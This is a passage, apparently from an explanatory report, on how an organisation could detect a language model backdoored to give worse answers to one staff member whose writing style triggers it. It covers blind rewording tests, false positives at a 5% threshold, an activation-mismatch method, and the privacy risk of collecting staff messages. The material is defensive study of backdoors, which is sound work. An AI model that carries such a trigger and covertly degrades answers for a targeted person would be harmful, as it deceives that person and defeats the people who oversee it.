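A subtle payload would still be hard to see. A tester could look for it by sending the model both Ines's original message and a plain rewording with the same content, then having someone compare the answers without knowing which is which. If her wording consistently gets worse answers, and her colleagues' wording doesn't, the model should be investigated further. With 200 people and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about ten would look suspicious by chance, so the tester would have to repeat the comparison for those people with new messages.

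Haselhorst and colleagues' method might help because it measures a mismatch in activations, so nobody has to recognise the payload. The organisation could add a group of prompts for each staff member and see whose prompts stand out. Nobody has reported trying this. The closest evidence that a target's own samples can expose a personal backdoor comes from the speech recognition model Whisper, where new recordings of the targets often activated the backdoors.

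The main problem is privacy. Staff would have to agree to let someone collect their messages, and an attacker who obtained the collection could use it to train a backdoor triggered by their writing. The organisation should therefore run the test on its own computers and delete the messages afterwards. It can do this with a downloaded model, but testing a model that is available only through its provider means sending the provider everyone's writing.
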